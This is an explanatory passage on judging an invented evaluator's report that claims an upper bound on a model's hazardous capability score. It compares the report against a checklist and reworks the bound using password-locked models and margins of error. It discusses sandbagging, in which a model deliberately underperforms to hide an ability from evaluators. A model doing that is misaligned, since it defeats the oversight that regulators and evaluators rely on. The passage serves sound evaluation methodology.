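Suppose an outside evaluator publishes a report on the model whose score rose from 29% to 33%. The evaluator calls 33% an upper bound, and a regulator would act at 40%. The table compares what this invented report states with what such a report should state.

| Item | What the report should state | What this report states |
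|---|---|---|
| Access | Which versions of the model the evaluators had, and what they knew about its training | The released weights, with no helpful-only version, earlier checkpoints or training history |
| Assumed actor | Whose skill, time and money the estimate covers, and whether it covers sandbagging by the model | "Malicious users" |
| Training effort | The methods, number of runs, cost, and general ability afterwards | One SFT run costing $300, with no test of general ability |
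| Demonstrations | How many there were, who wrote them, and how closely they matched the test | 60 similar questions with only the answer letters |
| Comparison models | How honest models, and models with a known hidden ability, responded to the same training | One honest model rose from 34% to 38% |
| Whether the score had stopped rising | Scores throughout training, and the effect of doubling it | 29%, 30%, 31% and 33%, with no longer run |
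| Safety margin | How far the score is below the threshold, after allowing for sampling error and imperfect elicitation | Seven points, with no allowance for either |
| Retesting | When readers should stop relying on the result | No date |

The report does not support its claim. The score was still rising when training stopped, and 60 answer letters may have been too few, since the password-locked models needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions. The honest model gained the same four points, so a hidden ability isn't needed to explain the suspect model's gain. But that comparison doesn't show that the training would have revealed a hidden ability. To test that, the evaluator needs to give the same training to a similar model with a known hidden ability, such as a password-locked one.

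Suppose the evaluator tries again with 400 training questions and several runs. The score levels off at 35%, doubling the training adds nothing, and general ability is unchanged. The same training recovers 80% of the hidden performance of a password-locked model. If it worked equally well on the suspect model, that model's full ability would be

$$29 + \frac{35 - 29}{0.8} = 36.5\%.$$

Assuming the two scores are independent, the margin of error with 200 questions is about eight points, so the true figure could be as high as 45%, which is over the regulator's threshold. With 2,000 questions and the same scores, the margin would be just under three points and the top of the range about 39%. These ranges account for imperfect elicitation only to the extent that the locked model resembles the suspect one. If the suspect model's ability is hidden in some other way, the training may have recovered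 much less than 80%.

The evaluator also has to say whom the bound covers. If the new runs cost $5,000, the evaluator could reasonably claim that someone with similar skill and data, and at most $5,000 to spend on fine-tuning, would probably score no more than 39% on this test. That claim wouldn't extend to a well-funded laboratory, and the evaluator couldn't rule out sandbagging unless Clymer's three premises held for the training used.

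The claim should have an expiry date too, because Clymer's argument holds only if the model and its surroundings stay fixed. The evaluator might promise to retest after six months, or sooner if someone publishes a better training method or scaffold. If the model scored higher then, the regulator would know that the earlier estimate no longer holds.
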